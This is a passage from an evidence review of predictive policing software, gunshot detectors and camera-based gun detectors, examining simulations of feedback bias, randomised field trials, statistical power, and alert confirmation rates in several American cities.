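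A simple moving average gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to PredPol's method. It doesn't depend on feedback either, because the simulation contained no patrols. The neglected districts were not always poor. Usaquén is among the wealthiest in Bogotá, while Kennedy is home to working-class and poorer residents.

To correct for underreporting, Akpinar and colleagues divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate. Most districts then got roughly the right number of marked squares, but often the wrong ones, because every square in a district received the same adjustment. A proper correction would need a reporting rate for each square, but surveys usually record where victims live, not where the crimes happened. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead looks for areas whose records differ from those of similar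 areas. Such a difference can prompt an audit, but it does not show how much crime is missing from the records.

Police who stopped using the software would face the same problem, because their officers read the same records. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, a preliminary draft by González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment with 182 captains of Colombia's national police. The captains saw the number of crime reports from two fictional neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents reported in each, and had to choose the neighbourhood with more crime. They were right 77 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41 per cent of the time when they had to adjust for reporting, which is worse than guessing. Advice from an algorithm that made the adjustment did not help on average, because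 the captains who most needed the advice overrode it.

### Forecasts against hot spot maps in Baltimore

These findings don't show whether forecasting software is less fair than the hot spot maps that many forces would otherwise use. Semsar and colleagues compared the fairness of the two in their Baltimore simulation, which also tested the accuracy of PredPol's method and the one-month and one-year maps. In all eight scenarios, each method's input data included crimes that its own simulated officers had detected.

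The researchers measured fairness in four ways. First, they classed each neighbourhood by its largest racial group and compared the average share of officers that Black and White neighbourhoods received. Second, they made the same comparison after dividing each neighbourhood's share of officers by its share of crime. The third and fourth measures did not include race. They used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to show how unevenly neighbourhoods received officers, in total and relative to crime.

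Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's method had the smallest racial gap in officers in five of the eight scenarios and did best on each of the other three fairness measures in six. It was also usually the most accurate, so greater fairness did not mean lower accuracy. The one-year map usually had the largest racial gaps, and the one-month map was the most uneven across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios.

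The trends over time were less favourable to PredPol. The table shows in how many of the eight scenarios each kind of unfairness grew during the simulation.

| | PredPol's method | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

On most measures, unfairness also grew fastest under PredPol's method, so a longer simulation might have reversed the fairness ranking, as had already happened with accuracy by the last day. Whenever a racial gap shrank, the software had started by favouring one group of neighbourhoods and was shifting officers towards the other, so the gap could reopen in the opposite direction.

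That shift was often towards White neighbourhoods. When PredPol's method used records of all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed (those whose share of officers exceeded their share of crime) were White, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. When it used only aggravated assaults, nearly all were Black, with Downtown the main exception. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations. Because the choice of crime type could reverse the direction of the shift, the results contradict the idea that such software always drifts towards Black neighbourhoods, but they don't show that bias against those neighbourhoods is rare.

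Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a full list of its crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same 40 per cent reporting rate, so their simulation excludes the distortion found in Bogotá. They also made patrols very good at finding crime. With a 50 per cent chance of detection per officer, three officers find 88 per cent of a neighbourhood's crimes, whereas police at the scene account for only about 6 per cent of real reports. The simulated feedback is therefore probably stronger than in practice.

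### From a simulated city to a real one

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for simulating feedback in systems that use machine learning, including predictive policing. The tool is meant to find which design choices and outside conditions matter most and, according to the paper, need not predict what will happen in a particular place. The policing simulations should be read the same way. They show that patrols can become badly skewed even if the software contains no racial data and every officer records crimes honestly. They can't be used to predict how large the skew will be in a given city, because each one assumes the quantities that determine it, such as the 20 per cent of extra crime in Oakland or the even chance of detection in Baltimore.

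It is uncertain whether feedback concentrates patrols or spreads them out, because none of these models accounts for patrols preventing crime. Akpinar and colleagues point out that successful patrols would reduce the number of reports, and the software might then spread patrols out by moving officers away from the places where they were preventing crime. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which classifies feedback loops mathematically, likewise finds that they can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias.

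Forecasts that PredPol issued provide a partial check on the simulations. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million of them for 38 American cities and counties. The areas with the most forecasts tended to have larger Black and Latino populations than their jurisdictions as a whole. In 20 jurisdictions, most White residents lived in areas with no forecasts or fewer than the median, while the same was true of most Black residents in only four. Biased records or real differences in crime could produce this pattern, and the forecasts alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations. In the 11 departments that released arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same on days with and without a forecast. These data show no sign of the extra arrests that would drive a feedback loop, but it is unclear how often officers followed the forecasts.

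According to The Markup, a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders found that the software would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrolling as White residents. The researchers could reduce the difference by changing the algorithm, though this made it somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt the change, which its chief executive said would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods" with the most victims.

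To measure a feedback loop in a real city, researchers would need to know where officers went, which recorded crimes they discovered themselves and how reporting differs between neighbourhoods. The Markup filed more than 100 public records requests, but only one department supplied more than a few days of data on how officers had responded to forecasts. Those records were so sparse that The Markup doubted their accuracy.

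## What field trials of forecast-led patrols found

A patrol may prevent the crime that was forecast, so researchers need to test the accuracy of forecasts separately from the effect of patrols. Plainfield's officers hardly used their forecasts, so the results there could show whether the forecasts were accurate but not whether using them reduced crime. To measure that effect, researchers need to compare places or days with forecast-led patrols to similar ones without them.

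Comparing crime before and after a police force buys the software isn't enough to show whether the software works. According to the R Street Institute, crime fell by 8 and 9 per cent in two Atlanta zones where police piloted PredPol in 2013, and rose in the other zones. But crime can change that much for other reasons. In Shreveport, Louisiana, property crime fell by 7 per cent in 2012 in three districts that used no forecasts. If researchers randomly choose which districts or days use forecasts, and include enough of them, such changes should affect both groups about equally.

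### Forecasts against human analysts

Mohler and colleagues compared PredPol's method with the judgement of police crime analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, a county in south-east England. For each 12-hour shift in a police division, the software and an analyst usually each marked 20 boxes of 150 by 150 metres on a map. In Kent, officers received neither map, so that part of the study tested accuracy only. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers measured each method's accuracy on the days when officers had the other method's map.

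| Share of crimes inside the boxes | Software | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The software's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts' boxes, but none of the three analysts did significantly better than a simple map of the past week's crimes. Those in Los Angeles mostly marked clusters of recent crimes, and the one in Kent mostly followed known prolific offenders. The software used a year of records, so a hot spot map based on a full year would have been a fairer comparison, but the trial did not include one. In Southwest, 97 per cent of the software's boxes were the same the next day and 62 per cent were the same a month later, which suggests that much of its advantage came from recognising long-standing hot spots.

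### The 7.4 per cent fall in Los Angeles

The patrol trial covered a total of 510 days across three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers got the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to spend their free time on patrol in the boxes marked on the map and to police them as they saw fit.

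Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the forecasts reduced crime by 7.4 per cent, while patrols using analysts' maps had no significant effect. The 7.4 per cent comes from a regression of each day's crimes on the minutes officers spent in the patrol boxes, not from a direct comparison of forecast days with analyst days. On forecast days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes (standard error 0.43). At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week than the 58 the regression predicts with no patrol in the boxes.

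On analyst days, 1,000 minutes of patrol were associated with 0.47 fewer crimes, with a standard error of 0.51. The estimates for forecast and analyst days differ by 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore did not show that forecasts prevent more crime than analysts' maps do. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes the 7.4 per cent as a significant difference from analyst-led patrols, although the paper reports no such test. *Micro Places*, from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, rates the study "very rigorous" and the method "effective".

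Another weakness of the regression is that the draw decided which map officers used, but not how long they patrolled. Officers visited the boxes when they were not answering calls, so they would have had less time to patrol on high-crime days even if patrols prevented nothing. The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In Southwest, the software's boxes contained only 4.7 per cent of crimes when officers were not using them, so preventing all of those crimes would not have reduced the division's total by 7.4 per cent. The rest of the fall would have to come from outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues suggest that offenders who see an officer may stop committing crimes for hours, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

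Comparing forecast days directly with analyst days avoids the problem of patrol time. The paper reports 346 crimes in the Foothill division over 62 forecast days and 347 over 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on forecast days and 8.9 on analyst days. These figures don't suggest a large advantage, but they can't exclude a small one. With about 2,000 crimes on each kind of day across the three divisions, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 9 per cent or more.

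Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in PredPol, including two of its co-founders, and the other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses the financial stakes on its first page. These stakes are a good reason to want an independent repeat of the patrol trial, though they don't make the accuracy results wrong.

### Arrests by ethnicity

Brantingham and colleagues compared forecast days with analyst days using records from this trial and found no significant racial difference in arrests. Officers made more arrests inside the software's boxes than inside the analysts', but after adjustment for the higher crime rate in the software's boxes, arrests were lower or unchanged.

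This result is evidence against the claim that switching from analysts to software quickly makes arrests more biased, but it is not evidence that either method is unbiased. Both relied on police records, and if both sent officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods too often, the comparison would still show no difference. The study also counted only arrests, so it left out stops and searches that ended without one.

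The trial also could not reveal a slow feedback loop. Crimes recorded on both kinds of day went into the same database, so any distortion that forecast-led patrols added would also have affected the analysts' maps. The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves, so it provides little evidence about drug offences, for which the simulated feedback was most worrying.

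### Forecasts against ordinary hot spot maps

RAND's evaluation of the Shreveport trial comes closest to testing whether forecasts are better than the maps most police already have. The police department built a model that estimated the chance of a property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. The model used recent crimes, calls about disorder, vandalism, juvenile arrests and the presence of residents on probation or parole. From June to December 2012, three randomly chosen districts sent overtime patrols to the high-risk squares, while three similar districts sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered.

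Property crime fell by about 40 offences per district in districts with the forecasts and by about 24 in those without them, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, so there is no statistical evidence that the forecasts helped.

Patrols in the marked squares varied widely. In two districts under one commander, officers worked in pairs and were exempt from routine calls. They stopped people for minor violations, such as walking in the road, and checked their records. They arrested those with warrants or serious past convictions and asked the others about local burglaries. In the third district, officers patrolled alone, also answered routine calls, and concentrated on truancy and drugs. Commanders never held the monthly meetings that were meant to set a common strategy. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to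 about 400 afterwards, as officers became ill, went on leave or chose better overtime work. One district had too few air-conditioned cars for the Louisiana summer.

In the first four months, property crime fell by 35 per cent in the first commander's districts relative to their comparison districts. This is weak evidence that forecasts work when police make the effort. RAND warns that it found the result by searching through many comparisons, and that crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much in earlier years. The energetic policing that accompanied the forecasts could also have caused the fall.

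The forecasts were weak. The model gave its highest-risk squares at least a 60 per cent chance of a crime within the month, but in the department's test on 2011 records, only 25 per cent of those squares had one. The map barely changed from month to month, and officers who looked at new maps told RAND's researchers they already knew where the hot spots were.

### Extra patrols against policing as usual

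*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested three ways for officers to use crime forecasts. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. Each day, a program called HunchLab selected three 500-foot squares per district for one eight-hour shift. In the first group, officers heard about the squares at roll call. The second group also assigned a marked car to the squares, and the third also assigned an unmarked car. The fourth group had no access to the forecasts and policed as usual. The trial covered property crime for about three months and then, with new random groups, violent crime for three months. The researchers counted crimes in the selected squares and the squares around them.

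| Compared with usual policing | Property crime | 95% interval | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told at roll call | +11% | −57% to +175% | +56% |
| Unmarked car | +13% | −57% to +184% | +4% |
| Marked car | −31% | −73% to +78% | +24% |

The interval shows that the data are consistent with anything from a very large fall to a large rise, although people often cite the 31 per cent fall as a success for predictive policing. None of the violent crime results was statistically significant either. There were only 68 property crimes and 24 violent crimes in the comparison areas of all five control districts combined. The design also put the software at a disadvantage. It had to mark three squares even in quiet districts, and it varied its choices slightly at random because officers in another city had found it boring to return to the same places.

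Even a clear fall in crime in the marked-car districts would not have shown that the forecasts were useful, because those districts also had a dedicated car, which might have worked as well in squares chosen from an ordinary hot spot map. Ratcliffe and colleagues say that measuring the software's efficacy was not their main aim. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)* concludes that the experiment did not have its intended effects on crime.

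A trial in Pittsburgh produced stronger evidence for the patrols. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) split each of the city's six police zones in half and alternated patrols between the halves weekly for a year, so each area served as its own comparison. Officers patrolled 36 squares a week, half of them long-standing hot spots and half places where the model predicted a brief rise in violent crime. Serious violent crime was 25.3 per cent lower in the patrolled squares than in squares the model had selected but the police had not been told about, a difference of 24 crimes (roughly 71 against 95).

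In a simple comparison, the difference between those two totals falls just short of statistical significance, but the researchers' regression on the number of patrols gives a significant result. In that regression, they found a benefit from foot patrols but not from car patrols. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no sign that crime had moved nearby or that the patrols had led to excessive arrests of minority residents. They stress that the police followed a community-oriented approach and that aggressive tactics could do substantial harm.

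The Pittsburgh trial also allows a rare comparison of simple and complex forecasts. The researchers tested ten models on past records. The most accurate for long-standing hot spots was the average number of crimes in each square over the previous 12 months, which needs no machine learning. A neural network was the most accurate for flare-ups. The published percentages imply that squares chosen with the simple average accounted for about 19 of the total reduction of 24 crimes, and squares chosen by the network for only about five. But the network's squares spread patrols more widely across the city, which the researchers count as a benefit because more neighbourhoods received protection.

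### Six field tests among 161 studies

*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) is a systematic review of forecasts of where crime will happen. Its search ended in September 2022, and 161 studies remained after screening. Of these, 155 tested or explored models on past records and only six tested police work in the field. Three of the six also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere, which put them in the review's strongest category. The review required models to combine several sources of data, so the Los Angeles trial, which used only crime reports, is not one of the six.

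Five of the six studies reported some benefit, but few tested forecasting itself. In Lowell, researchers selected 34 hot spots and randomly chose half for tailored problem-solving, after which calls about crime fell by 19.8 per cent. The researchers had selected both halves in the same way, so the result shows the value of what police did at the hot spots. The review found no information on a control group in a Nashville study of traffic enforcement. It also describes Philadelphia's 31 per cent fall as significant, but the original paper does not.

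The review concludes that the evidence is too limited to say that forecast-led policing works. Its larger group of studies, which tested prediction models on past records, can't fill that gap, because 130 of the 134 reported favourable results and the review attributes this partly to journals and researchers preferring success.

### How large a trial would need to be

The R Street Institute concludes from these trials that "the more rigorous the test, the more modest the findings". The trials may instead have been too small and too poorly carried out to show anything. RAND calculated that its trial had at most a 30 per cent chance of detecting the effects it sought, and that crime would have had to fall by about 30 per cent for the trial to detect the change reliably.

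A rough calculation shows how demanding a better trial would be. Suppose a control group has C crimes and patrols reduce crime by a share d, so the treated group has C × (1 − d). If crimes occur independently, the difference of d × C has a standard error of √((2 − d) × C). For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, the difference should be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

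C = 7.84 × (2 − d) / d²

At the rates in Philadelphia's control areas, with five districts in each group and one shift a day, a trial would need to last this long:

| Fall in crime to detect | Crimes needed in control group | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 148 | 6 months | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 353 | 1.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 10% | 1,490 | 5.4 years | 15.6 years |

These figures are optimistic, because crimes come in clusters and districts differ. They also apply only to comparisons between extra patrols and no extra patrols. Showing that one map prevents more crime than another is far harder. The accuracy figures for Southwest imply that, if patrols prevented a quarter of the crimes in the boxes, the software's map would cut the division's crime by 1.2 per cent and the analyst's by 0.5 per cent. Detecting that difference from total crime counts would take about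 370,000 crimes under each map, and the Los Angeles trial had about 2,000.

None of these trials could have found a modest advantage for forecasts in crime totals, so the second reading is right on that point. But for long-standing hot spots, the evidence that forecasts add little also includes Pittsburgh's accuracy test and the Shreveport officers who already knew the places on their maps. There is stronger evidence for concentrating patrols than for any particular software. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (2024), a review that pools earlier studies, concludes that patrols are more effective when police target them more closely at specific places and times.

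Researchers could learn more from a trial by making both a forecast and a year-long hot spot map every day, giving officers one at random, and counting crimes in the boxes on both maps. Crimes in the boxes officers didn't know about would show which map was more accurate. Comparing the same map's boxes with and without patrols would show how much crime the patrols prevented. In Southwest, the software's boxes had 46 crimes on days when officers didn't have its map and 38 on days when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. To detect a 25% fall, the trial would have needed about 220 crimes in the unpatrolled boxes, or about a year of data from three divisions like Southwest.

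## What alert records show about gunshot and weapon detectors

In the American cities that publish figures, most gunshot detector alerts remain unconfirmed, and much of the argument about these systems is over how to count those alerts. Detectors should still be easier to check than crime forecasts, because a patrol might prevent a forecast crime but can't prevent a shot that has already been fired.

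### How sensors locate a shot

ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's gunshot detector, uses outdoor microphones with synchronised clocks. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone 170 metres farther from the gun picks up the shot half a second later. The difference between two arrival times places the gun on a curve, and a third microphone adds another curve that crosses it. The curves sometimes cross at two points, so the software needs a fourth microphone to ensure a single answer.

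In a city, the sound also bounces off buildings, so the software searches for the largest set of pulses whose arrival times fit a single source. Echoes reach each sensor by a different path. Their arrival times rarely fit a single source, and the software discards them.

In *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*, Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021) analysed test shots from three firearms at nine positions in Pittsburgh. When six or more sensors picked up a shot, the software placed it within 15 metres of its true position 96 per cent of the time. All the researchers worked for the company that makes the software, and Pittsburgh had unusually many sensors. The test used only real gunshots, so it couldn't measure how often the system mistakes fireworks for gunfire.

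A classifier then sorts gunfire from other noises. An employee at the company's review centre listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and the number of sensors involved, and confirms or changes the classification, ideally within 60 seconds. Police receive an alert only if the reviewer decides the sound was gunfire. In New York in June 2023, this took an average of 43 seconds. Dispatching officers took another 50 seconds, and their journey took three minutes.

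### What counts as a false alarm

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* examined the 940 alerts that police received that month. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13 per cent) and traced 47 to something else, such as firecrackers (5 per cent). They found no evidence either way for the other 771 (82 per cent). Precision was therefore between 13 per cent, if all the unconfirmed alerts were false, and 95 per cent, if all were real.

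Critics tend to base their arguments on the lower figure. The comptroller's auditors calculated that police spent 427 hours that month on alerts they could not confirm or found to be false, and called this a potential waste. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, criticises "false positive" reports and cites a Chicago study in which 89 per cent of alerts led police to no gun crime. That study counted what police found, so the 89 per cent includes alerts for real shots that left no trace.

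Supporters base their case on the higher figure. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* stresses that relatively few alerts are proven false, though it grants that police often find no actionable evidence. The company responded that the audit used the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. New York's police argue that the confirmed share reflects only the first visit to the scene and that later evidence may confirm more alerts, but they don't track whether it does. A real shot might go unconfirmed because revolvers don't eject casings, some shooters pick theirs up, and a single casing is hard to find in the dark. But fireworks leave no casings either, so a lack of evidence is consistent with both a real shot and a false alert.

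Three evaluations compare sensor alerts with emergency calls about gunfire, which police also struggle to confirm. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) covers a year-long trial in three square miles of Durham, North Carolina. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) covers 18 months in Fayetteville, in the same state. *FY21 – SPI ShotSpotter Expansion Evaluation* (Mares, Murphy and Maier, 2026) uses records from St. Louis, Missouri, from January 2021 to September 2025.

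| Share confirmed | Sensors only | Sensors and a call | Call only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durham | 73 of 825 (9%) | 96 of 214 (45%) | 113 of 408 (28%) |
| Fayetteville | 183 of 771 (24%) | 137 of 204 (67%) | no data |
| St. Louis, first visit | 1,964 of 46,700 (4%) | 1,098 of 3,671 (30%) | 2,271 of 11,621 (20%) |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because each city had its own rule for confirmation. Fayetteville had a generous rule that accepted any evidence, witness, arrest or police report. Within each row, police confirmed far fewer alerts when nobody had called. Many of those alerts may have been false, or people may call about the shootings that are easiest to confirm, such as those with many shots, a victim or a witness who stays to talk. In St. Louis, police confirmed 6 per cent of calls that reported shots and nothing more, and the gap nearly disappears if the comparison includes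 only those calls.

Comparing alerts by the number of shots doesn't show how many were false either. When nobody called the police in Fayetteville, officers found casings after 23 per cent of alerts for multiple gunshots, 11 per cent of those for a single shot and 8 per cent of those for "probable gunfire". The rate may be lower for single shots because one casing is harder to find than several, or because a single bang is easier to mistake for a shot. Gettleman and Kendall conclude that they can't assess the system's accuracy. Cook and Soliman conclude that there were probably some false positives in Durham, but that there is no way to estimate how many.

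Mares and colleagues, two of whom work for the St. Louis police, are more confident. They conclude that the system "produces few false positives", but they infer this from how often police found evidence and how many homicides matched an alert, neither of which is a count of false alarms. They also put the confirmed share at 28 per cent by adding 6 per cent of 50,371 gunfire incidents to 22 per cent of 16,729 follow-up searches. The percentages have different denominators, so their sum has no clear meaning. Adding the counts instead gives about 6,800 confirmations, or 13 per cent of the incidents.

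Their best evidence comes from Dutchtown, a neighbourhood where the sensors went live in March 2025 and police followed up almost every alert. Officers confirmed 57 of 605 incidents on the first visit. Follow-up searches confirmed 114 more, which tripled the confirmed share to 28 per cent and supports the company's claim that many unconfirmed alerts are real. But some of the casings could have come from earlier shootings on the same street, and more than 70 per cent of the incidents stayed unresolved.

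Police in San Jose, California, classified most alerts from a rival system, made by Flock Safety, as either gunfire or false. Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) reports that the system sent 123 alerts in its first four months, of which police confirmed 50 per cent as gunfire and 34 per cent as false. After the company recalibrated its sensors in July 2023, 81 per cent were confirmed, 7 per cent were false and 12 per cent were undetermined. Precision therefore rose from between 50 and 66 per cent to between 81 and 93 per cent, depending on how many undetermined alerts were gunfire, although a seasonal change in fireworks may have contributed. San Jose appears to be the only city that requires its police to publish such data.

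### Shots the sensors missed

Recall is easier to estimate for shootings that injure someone, because police usually learn of them in other ways. In Durham's trial area, 52 known shootings wounded or killed someone. The sensors produced an alert for 26 of them, and residents called in 50 of them. Police learned of only two through the sensors alone.

Some of the missed shootings happened inside a building or a car, where the system isn't designed to detect shots reliably. But eight of the misses were failures, in shootings that hit 14 people. The system gave no signal in four, a reviewer wrongly rejected the sound in three, and the software put the shot in the wrong place in one. If the other 18 missed shootings were all outside what the system is designed to detect, recall on the rest was 26 of 34, or 76 per cent. For all 282 confirmed shootings, including those that hit nobody, recall was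 60 per cent for the sensors and 74 per cent for callers. Both figures are probably too high, because the count leaves out shootings that neither source reported.

Mares and colleagues matched 94 of 144 outdoor homicides in St. Louis (65 per cent) to an alert, and 19 to sounds that the system had picked up but dismissed. The system dismissed 168,554 sounds and forwarded 68,010 over the period, so a lower threshold would have detected a few more homicides but could have sent police many more false alarms. They suggest instead that detectives search the dismissed recordings when they already know of a shooting.

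New York's contract measures something that looks like recall but isn't. It requires a score of at least 90 per cent on this formula:

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a correct detection, so false alarms raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed another five, for a score of 78 per cent. An additional 165 false alarms would have raised the score to 90 per cent. If police confirmed 13 per cent of the 105 alerts, as they did across the city in June 2023, the system caught about 14 confirmed shootings that month and failed to report 30, a recall of about a third.

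### Whether police arrive sooner

Faster police response is the best-supported benefit. In New York, officers arrived 98 seconds sooner on average after a sensor alert than after a call about outdoor shots. The police say the real gain is larger, because callers may hesitate before dialing. In Durham, the median response time to gunfire reports fell by 74 seconds more in the trial area than in the rest of the city.

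Whether alerts speed up police response depends on how police handle them. Officers in Fayetteville arrived about two minutes sooner after an alert than after a call alone, but the department tells them to go straight to alerts without waiting for a dispatcher. In St. Louis, alerts cluster at night, when few officers are on duty, and have a lower priority than reports that someone has been shot. After the sensors went live in Dutchtown, average travel times to gunfire reports rose by almost four minutes relative to a neighbouring area. Dispatch times rose by almost nine minutes, though that increase could be due to chance.

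Extra alerts can also delay help for other people. Topper and Ferrazares (2023) found that Chicago's alerts, about 70 a day, took officers away from 911 emergencies. Vital City reports that officers were dispatched one minute later and arrived nearly two minutes later. Cook and Soliman do not endorse the Chicago study's findings. In Durham, alerts with no accompanying 911 call added 2.3 deployments a day, about 2 per cent of the city's calls at that priority level, so a large delay was unlikely there.

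Alerts could save lives by getting officers to victims sooner. In one Durham case, an alert came 47 seconds before the first call, and officers arrived within four minutes and stopped a victim's bleeding. Cook and Soliman think it is plausible but uncertain that the alert saved him. SoundThinking argues in *The Real Math Behind Detroit’s Gunshot Detection Debate* that even a small percentage of alerts can lead officers to hundreds of victims. That is a fair objection to judging the system by precision alone, but it doesn't show how many of those victims would have died without the alert. Divya Ramjee, who studies the technology at the Rochester Institute of Technology, says researchers have not found lower death rates in areas with the sensors.

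### Evidence, solved cases and shootings

*The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2023) compared areas with and without sensors in Kansas City, Missouri, and Chicago over more than a decade. Kansas City's system covered 3.5 square miles and reported 11,517 gunfire incidents by the end of 2019. Chicago's grew to about 100 square miles, cost an estimated $8.8 million to $12.3 million a year, and reported 85,572 incidents from February 2017 to the end of 2019.

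With the sensors, officers generally reached gunfire faster and parked closer to the right spot, though according to Gettleman and Kendall's summary, officers in Chicago took longer to reach fatal shootings. Police also recovered more evidence. Kansas City collected about 30 per cent more ballistic evidence than the comparison area, and Chicago's police were 45 per cent more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting.

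None of this reduced the number of shootings or led police to solve more of them in either city. In Route Fifty's *What cities should know about ShotSpotter technology* (2024), Eric Piza also reports that police in Kansas City's sensor area were more likely to class reports of shots as "unfounded", which there meant that officers found no evidence. In New York, the word meant that officers had identified another cause. Piza calls false alerts "one viable explanation" for the Kansas City result.

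SoundThinking's *Dr. Eric Piza Research on ShotSpotter* cites the same research as proof of what Piza calls a "procedural benefit". The findings do support the claim that police learn of more gunfire and collect more casings, but they provide no evidence that police catch more gunmen.

In Durham, of the 825 sensor alerts that no resident called in, 71 produced evidence and seven led to an arrest, counting one unrelated traffic citation. Police would probably have missed these cases without the sensors. But when a resident had also called, the sensors made no measurable difference to arrests, evidence or witness interviews. In Dutchtown, recorded weapons offences roughly doubled relative to the neighbouring area as police found more casings, but gun arrests did not rise. This may be because much gunfire hits nobody and a casing rarely identifies the person who fired.

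The 2026 Detroit study has the weakest results. Tian An Wong of the University of Michigan-Dearborn and Ramjee described their team's study to The Conversation (2026). Of 5,853 alerts from the system's first two years, two led to an arrest (0.03 per cent) and 798 to a recovered firearm (14 per cent). Response times did not change. Calls about gunshots fell by 47 per cent at first but returned to their earlier level after about a year. A lasting fall would have mattered because police confirm alerts most often when someone has also called.

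The two outcome figures are hard to reconcile. In Fayetteville, police recovered a gun after fewer than 3 per cent of alerts in every zone but made arrests more often than that study found in Detroit. Detroit's records may therefore omit arrests logged elsewhere or count other evidence as firearms. Wong says arrest rates are a poor measure of the system's success.

Detroit's police chief, Todd Bettison, replied in *Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy* (Detroit Free Press, 2026) that the study predates the full roll-out. For 2025, he credited the system with 256 arrests at a budget briefing in March 2026 but with 78 at a council meeting in May. He also wrote that 24.5 per cent of alerts in 2025 came without a 911 call, which he presented as a sign of how much gunfire would otherwise go unreported. That share was 79 per cent in Durham and Fayetteville. If Detroit counts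 the same way, most of its alerts duplicate residents' 911 calls.

Few studies provide much evidence on whether the sensors reduce shootings, because shootings are rare in small areas. In Dutchtown, gun assaults fell by about 40 per cent relative to the neighbouring area. Mares and colleagues call this result, which is based on 28 assaults in about six months, promising but not conclusive. Outdoor gun assaults, which sensors could most plausibly affect, fell by less, and that fall could easily be due to chance. The Chicago and Kansas City results deserve more weight because they cover years of data, although they can't rule out a small effect.

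### Cameras that look for guns

A visual weapon detector learns from images in which people have drawn boxes around guns. It then scans frames from ordinary security cameras and scores how closely each region resembles a gun. If a score passes a threshold, the software sends the image to a person. The detector misses guns hidden in a bag or under a coat. It can also mistake a phone, a tool or a shadow for a gun, especially when the object appears small in the picture.

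The number of images makes false alarms hard to avoid. If a school has 100 cameras and the software checks one frame a second from each for ten hours a day, it checks 3.6 million frames a day. A false positive rate of one in a million would still produce three or four false alarms a day, even if nobody brought a gun to the school all year. Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row helps prevent false alarms from flickers and shadows, but helps less with an object that keeps looking like a gun from the same angle.

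Unlike a gunshot alert, a camera alert includes a picture that a reviewer can often judge at once. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, a reviewer judged the picture correctly, but armed police still came. At about seven in the evening, the school's software, made by Omnilert, flagged a 16-year-old student's crumpled bag of crisps as a possible gun while he sat outside with friends after football practice. Omnilert said its reviewers checked the image and forwarded it to the school district's security staff within seconds.

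The security staff saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert within minutes. The principal had also received the alert but apparently did not notice the cancellation, and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who asked the local precinct for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, made the student kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon.

Omnilert said afterwards that the process had "functioned as intended", and the district's superintendent also defended the system. Their defence holds for the detection stage, since the software is meant to flag doubtful objects for people to judge, but not for the whole process. The company's reviewers passed on a false alarm, and although the district's staff cancelled it, the principal still reported it and the police still responded. A better image classifier would have made this error less likely, but one person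 could still have cancelled an alert while another was acting on it.

ShotSpotter avoids that problem by sending police an alert only after a reviewer has approved it, so rejected sounds need no cancellation. But a reviewer's mistake can leave police unaware of a real shooting, as happened three times in Durham. A school that receives alerts before the final check could instead send every cancellation to everyone who got the alert, and require staff to confirm that an alert is still active before they call the police.

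## What is known about AI that reads tips, posts and news for threats

Written threats are harder to classify than gunshots because the same words can be a plan, a joke, a quotation or a lie. Software that scans tips, posts and news articles therefore mostly selects and sorts what people will read, and its most serious errors may occur when it leaves messages out.

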